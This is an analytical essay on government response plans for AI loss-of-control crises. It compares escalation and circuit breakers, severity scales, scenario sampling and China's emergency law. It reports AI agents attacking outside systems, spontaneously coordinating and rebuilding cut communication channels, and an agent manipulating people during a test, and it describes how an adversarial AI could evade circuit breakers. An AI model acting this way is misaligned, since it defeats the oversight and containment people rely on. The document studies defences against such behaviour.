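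The arrangements were still changing at the end of November. Trump had removed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director, and Clayton was filling in for him, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). The nominee for the post is Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. On 25 November the White House said it would reorganise its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but it gave no completion date, according to EdexLive.

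A bill that House Democrats Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson reintroduced on 8 October would return CISA to a central role. It would create an AI security task force inside the agency within a year of becoming law, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The task force would coordinate CISA's work on AI, advise organisations on threats and identify gaps in its workforce. It would deal with cybersecurity, so an agent that sent the police a false tip without hacking anything would probably fall outside its remit.

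## Proposed response plans for AI crises with and without an adversary

The federal practices of October 2026 are meant for companies whose own agents break out. Researchers have also proposed plans for governments to use if AI systems escape control and threaten a whole country. The researchers disagree about how much these plans should depend on whether there is an adversary.

### Escalation for adversaries, circuit breakers for accidents

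*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the adversary the most weight. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help, so governments can only work to prevent such cases. The paper plans a response for the extremely costly cases, which it divides into two groups.

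In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. An accidental loss of control has systemic causes, such as AI agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, or a society depending on AI for so long that it can no longer manage without it.

Gruetzemacher's scheme treats the AI system itself as the adversary, whereas PPD-41 deals with hostile people and states. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore had perhaps several hundred adversaries by his definition and none by PPD-41's. His scheme does not cover a criminal who uses a published model to hack a hospital, because a person controls the model.

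He recommends escalation against an adversarial system. Officials start with limited measures and move to harsher ones if those fail, with increasingly senior people authorising each step. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, but its main purpose here is to keep the response proportionate.

For accidents he recommends circuit breakers that are installed in advance, act automatically and reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. A breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

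Both kinds of response come in three classes, according to how much they disrupt.

| Class | Disruption | Adversarial system | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | Automatic off switches; points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Restrictions on networks and computing, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns under regulators' powers |
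| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Officials should move to a higher class only when the incident's harm is roughly as great as the harm the measures would do. Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for an imminent loss of humanity's power over its own future. He thinks automatic breakers are generally wrong for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. However, his summary table includes them there.

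Every incident described so far would be Class 0 if it fitted his definition. One of his examples is an agent that attacks outside systems from a data centre using unknown software flaws, until staff notice, stop it and make later tests more secure. He published this example in May 2026, and OpenAI's agents did something very similar in July.

### Whether accidents stop when the links are cut

Gruetzemacher recommends breakers for accidents because, he says, accidents involve "dynamics that cease when systemic coupling is broken". Systems are coupled when one reacts directly to what another does, with little time or slack in between. For example, a falling price can make one trading program sell, which lowers the price further and makes the next program sell.

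Some invented numbers show why cutting links can work. Suppose that each automated action provokes 1.5 more on average. By the tenth round, one original action has led to

1.5^10 ≈ 58 actions.

If a breaker cuts enough links to lower the average to 0.5, the whole chain comes to only

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 actions.

When there is no adversary, the breaker can stop the chain without cutting every link, and nobody needs to know what started it. This reasoning fails against an adversary, who will look for new links.

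The claim holds reasonably well for the CrowdStrike outage, a fast automatic process that involved no AI. Withdrawing the faulty file prevented new crashes but did not repair the computers that had already crashed.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, and Gruetzemacher lists spontaneous coordination among the causes of accidental loss of control. But the agents behaved much like human intruders. OpenAI cut the link between them when it rebuilt its server, and the next agents had a new message board within a day of the tests resuming. These agents could replace a channel that had been closed, which trading programs can't do when regulators close an exchange.

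Gruetzemacher describes two mixed cases. In "emergent autonomous dynamics", AI systems deep inside several kinds of infrastructure reinforce one another's behaviour until it looks like a hostile campaign, though none of them intends one. If he is right that the systems are reinforcing one another, cutting the links between them would end the crisis. But responders would first have to believe that the behaviour wasn't hostile, and the links would probably also be carrying electricity or payments that people need.

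The other case, "slow capture", is a gradual loss of control as people come to depend on AI and forget how to do the work themselves. He counts this as accidental, but it has no fast chain reaction for a breaker to interrupt. Disconnecting the AI would cut people off from services that only it could still provide. The remedy would be to keep people trained and alternatives working, which takes years.

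His claim therefore seems right for fast interactions between systems that cannot reconnect themselves. The important difference is whether the source of the trouble adapts to the response, which people's intentions only roughly indicate.

He partly allows for this by requiring responders to remove the threat before they relax containment, since otherwise the danger returns. After an accident, this might mean switching off whatever let the systems coordinate. He also recommends restarting in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why this precaution is needed even when the trouble looks like a technical fault.

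His biggest omission is detection and verification, including how responders would tell an adversarial system from an accident. His two responses differ from the start, so a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. He acknowledges this omission, and also says that the distinction between breakers and escalation is underdeveloped and that he has not dealt with international coordination.

### Plans that begin with severity

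*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), which Somani, Friedman and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition covers both an AI that resists people and one that merely malfunctions.

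They divide their advice into detecting a loss of control, escalating the response and containing the system. They found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter. They consider ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but say they may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

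Their recommendations include a shared definition, regular drills at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, and government tracking of computing resources. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting. The October practices define a control incident but do not set the missing threshold.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading loss of control by its severity and how long it persists. Both measures apply whether or not the AI meant any harm. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses a scale of numbered levels. At Level 5, the highest, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work, and the harm is widespread.

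IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from that summer at Level 2, including one in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude tried to manipulate people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. IST could rate them without deciding whether the agents were adversaries, because unauthorised action on real systems was enough.

A severity scale helps officials decide how many people to call and how senior they should be, but it is less useful for deciding what those people should do. A runaway trading system and an AI that is copying itself might both reach Level 4, but resetting quickly would be sensible for the trading system and reckless for the self-copying AI.

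### Sampling scenarios without predicting them

Mengesha and colleagues start from the abilities a government would need. Planners usually rank risks by likelihood and prepare for the most likely ones, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihoods. For example, an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19.

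A list of scenarios can also look broad but be lopsided. In the mid-2000s the US government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed in an emergency. Planners were supposed to prepare for all hazards, but twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

Mengesha and colleagues try to control this by choosing the dimensions of their scenarios in advance. They consider four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biology and in cyberattacks. Each class has three yes-or-no dimensions, which give eight combinations to fill with a scenario. Intent is a dimension for every class except loss of control. If planners fill every combination, nobody intends the outcome in half the cyber scenarios. By comparison, 3 of the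 15 national scenarios were not about terrorism.

The loss-of-control class understandably leaves out intent, since no person intends to lose control. As a result, the scenarios are not designed to distinguish an AI that works against people from one that does not, which Gruetzemacher considers the most important difference for responders.

The next step is to list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. For each capability and scenario, the team asked whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also gave it a score from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and another for harmful side effects.

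A government can then apply the decision rule that suits its aims. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. Other rules count only decisive measures, rule out any harm to third parties, focus on capabilities with no substitute, or protect against only the worst cases.

The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each. In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 were indispensable. If a government needed 12 capabilities and had a 90 percent chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, its chance of having them all would be

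0.9^12 ≈ 0.28, or 28 percent.

The raters also thought governments could improvise less in a loss-of-control crisis than in a cyberattack. The gap between the capabilities needed and those that could be improvised was 62 percent for loss of control and 36 percent for cyberattacks.

The figure of 12 out of 13 is probably high partly because of how the team defined "indispensable". A capability also counted if an indispensable measure depended on it, so one essential measure could make several others essential too. Mengesha and colleagues call their set of ratings "arguably underpowered" and treat the rankings as tentative. They acknowledge that the ratings reflect the raters' prior beliefs, that a different team would have drawn up different scenarios, and that the method does not specify when to act.

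More usefully, most of the pilot's decision rules gave similar rankings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which mobilisation qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and cutting off deployed models in 32 percent. If the pattern holds with more ratings, a government could begin with coordination before settling its attitude to risk.

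The pilot's published results compare classes of crisis, not intended and unintended crises, so they don't show whether an adversary changes what a government needs. The scenarios in three classes already include both intended and unintended crises, so a fuller study could test this directly. Mengesha and colleagues' criticism that earlier studies each cover a single class of crisis is unfair to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examined the US government's readiness for three different AI scenarios.

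### China's emergency law

China's general emergency law, the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), defines emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that happen suddenly, cause or may cause serious social harm, and call for emergency measures. The law covers four phases: prevention, early warning, response and rescue, and reconstruction. The county government responds first and passes control to a higher level of government if it cannot cope.

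The phrase "may cause" is useful for AI because it could cover a dangerous test result before anyone is hurt, but the word "suddenly" would probably exclude slow capture.

*Emergency Response Law 2024 Revision Comparison* (Wei, 2024) reproduces the law's final text, and several of the later provisions fill gaps in the American doctrine. An organisation that has an accident must immediately control the source of danger and report to the county government. Governments can require organisations to supply information needed for the response, whereas under PPD-41 a private company mostly decides what to disclose. Under the law, the response ends when the threat and harm are controlled or eliminated, while under PPD-41 it ends when the agencies' workload falls.

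Officials can also suspend a business that failed to remove a danger it knew about, if a sufficiently serious emergency followed, without having to show that anyone meant harm. Suspension would do a large AI company much more damage than the accompanying fine, which is at most one million yuan.

The law still distinguishes between causes. It grades natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents on four levels of severity, but not public security incidents. Those have their own list of measures, such as separating people who are fighting and guarding government buildings. If an AI agent escaped, officials would have to decide whether to treat the escape as an accident or a public security incident. The law also places the inquiry into causes after the response. That works for a flood, but a developer needs to know why an agent misbehaved before restarting it, so a country that copied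 the law for AI would have to begin the inquiry earlier.

China has already extended this system to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with the same four phases, ten incident categories and four severity levels. Zhang and colleagues consider Chinese rules stronger on harmful content and security than on catastrophes, and propose that developers commit in advance to tests and safeguards, as some American companies have.

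Early in 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. An official warning listed misleading instructions, faulty configuration and malicious takeover as possible causes of unauthorised actions. Regulators restricted the agent at state-owned firms and government agencies without needing to know which of the three would happen first. This was a precaution against modest harm, so it is weak evidence of how China's system would manage a catastrophe.

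Other countries would not want to copy everything in the law, which places emergency response under the leadership of the Communist Party and gives officials a large role in deciding which information about an emergency is false.

### One plan or two

A government could write one plan for all AI crises and use the part on pursuing an attacker only when needed, or it could write separate plans for attacks and accidents.

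The best argument for a single plan is that, with separate plans, responders would have to choose one before they knew the cause. A two-part NIST handbook would have the same problem. China faced it at the beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic, when local governments were unsure whether to apply the emergency law or the law on infectious diseases, as Cao Yanlin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls. Under the revised emergency law, that law is the general rule, and the disease law prevails where it has a provision. AI could have the same arrangement, with a common plan and special rules for agents or published models.

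A single plan is also easier to rehearse, and it uses people who already know one another. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends extending existing crisis arrangements with modular tools for AI. It suggests starting with those of the Financial Stability Board, an international body, for financial shocks. RAND already runs exercises in which participants act as senior US national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Officials who practised one plan in several such scenarios, with and without an adversary, would learn at what point the responses to the two kinds of crisis start to differ.

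The strongest argument for separate plans is that a good response to an accident can be a bad response to an adversary. Investigators pursuing an attacker may need to keep their findings quiet, but after an accident it is usually better to publish the fault quickly and reassure witnesses that they can admit mistakes. An adversary that knows what trips a circuit breaker can stay just below the limit, or trip it on purpose so that the shutdown itself causes damage.

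There is also a political argument for separate plans. Gruetzemacher expects circuit breakers to be fairly easy to adopt politically, because markets and power grids already have them, while preparing to escalate against an adversary would require national-security authority. If a government put both into one plan, disagreement over the rest might delay the breakers for years. This seems to me the more practical objection to a common plan, but officials can meet it by adopting the plan in stages, starting with the breakers.

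The case for a single plan is stronger overall, because separate plans are most useful once responders know the cause, and a single plan can branch at that point. The branch should depend mainly on whether the source of the crisis adapts to the response. Responders can observe this when something they disconnected reconnects by another route, without having to prove what an AI system intended. Until they know, they should assume the source will adapt, and they should restart systems only in isolation.

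The history of the national planning scenarios shows that a common plan can become a plan against enemies without anyone deciding that it should. Sampling scenarios as Mengesha and colleagues do would help prevent this, as would a rule for closing the threat line, which PPD-41 lacks. A revised directive could let the coordination group close that line once investigators had looked for an attacker and found none. The group could then pass the investigators' evidence to the people repairing the systems, and reopen the line if new evidence appeared. The developer should not decide when to close or reopen the line, because it has a stake in whether an attacker is found.
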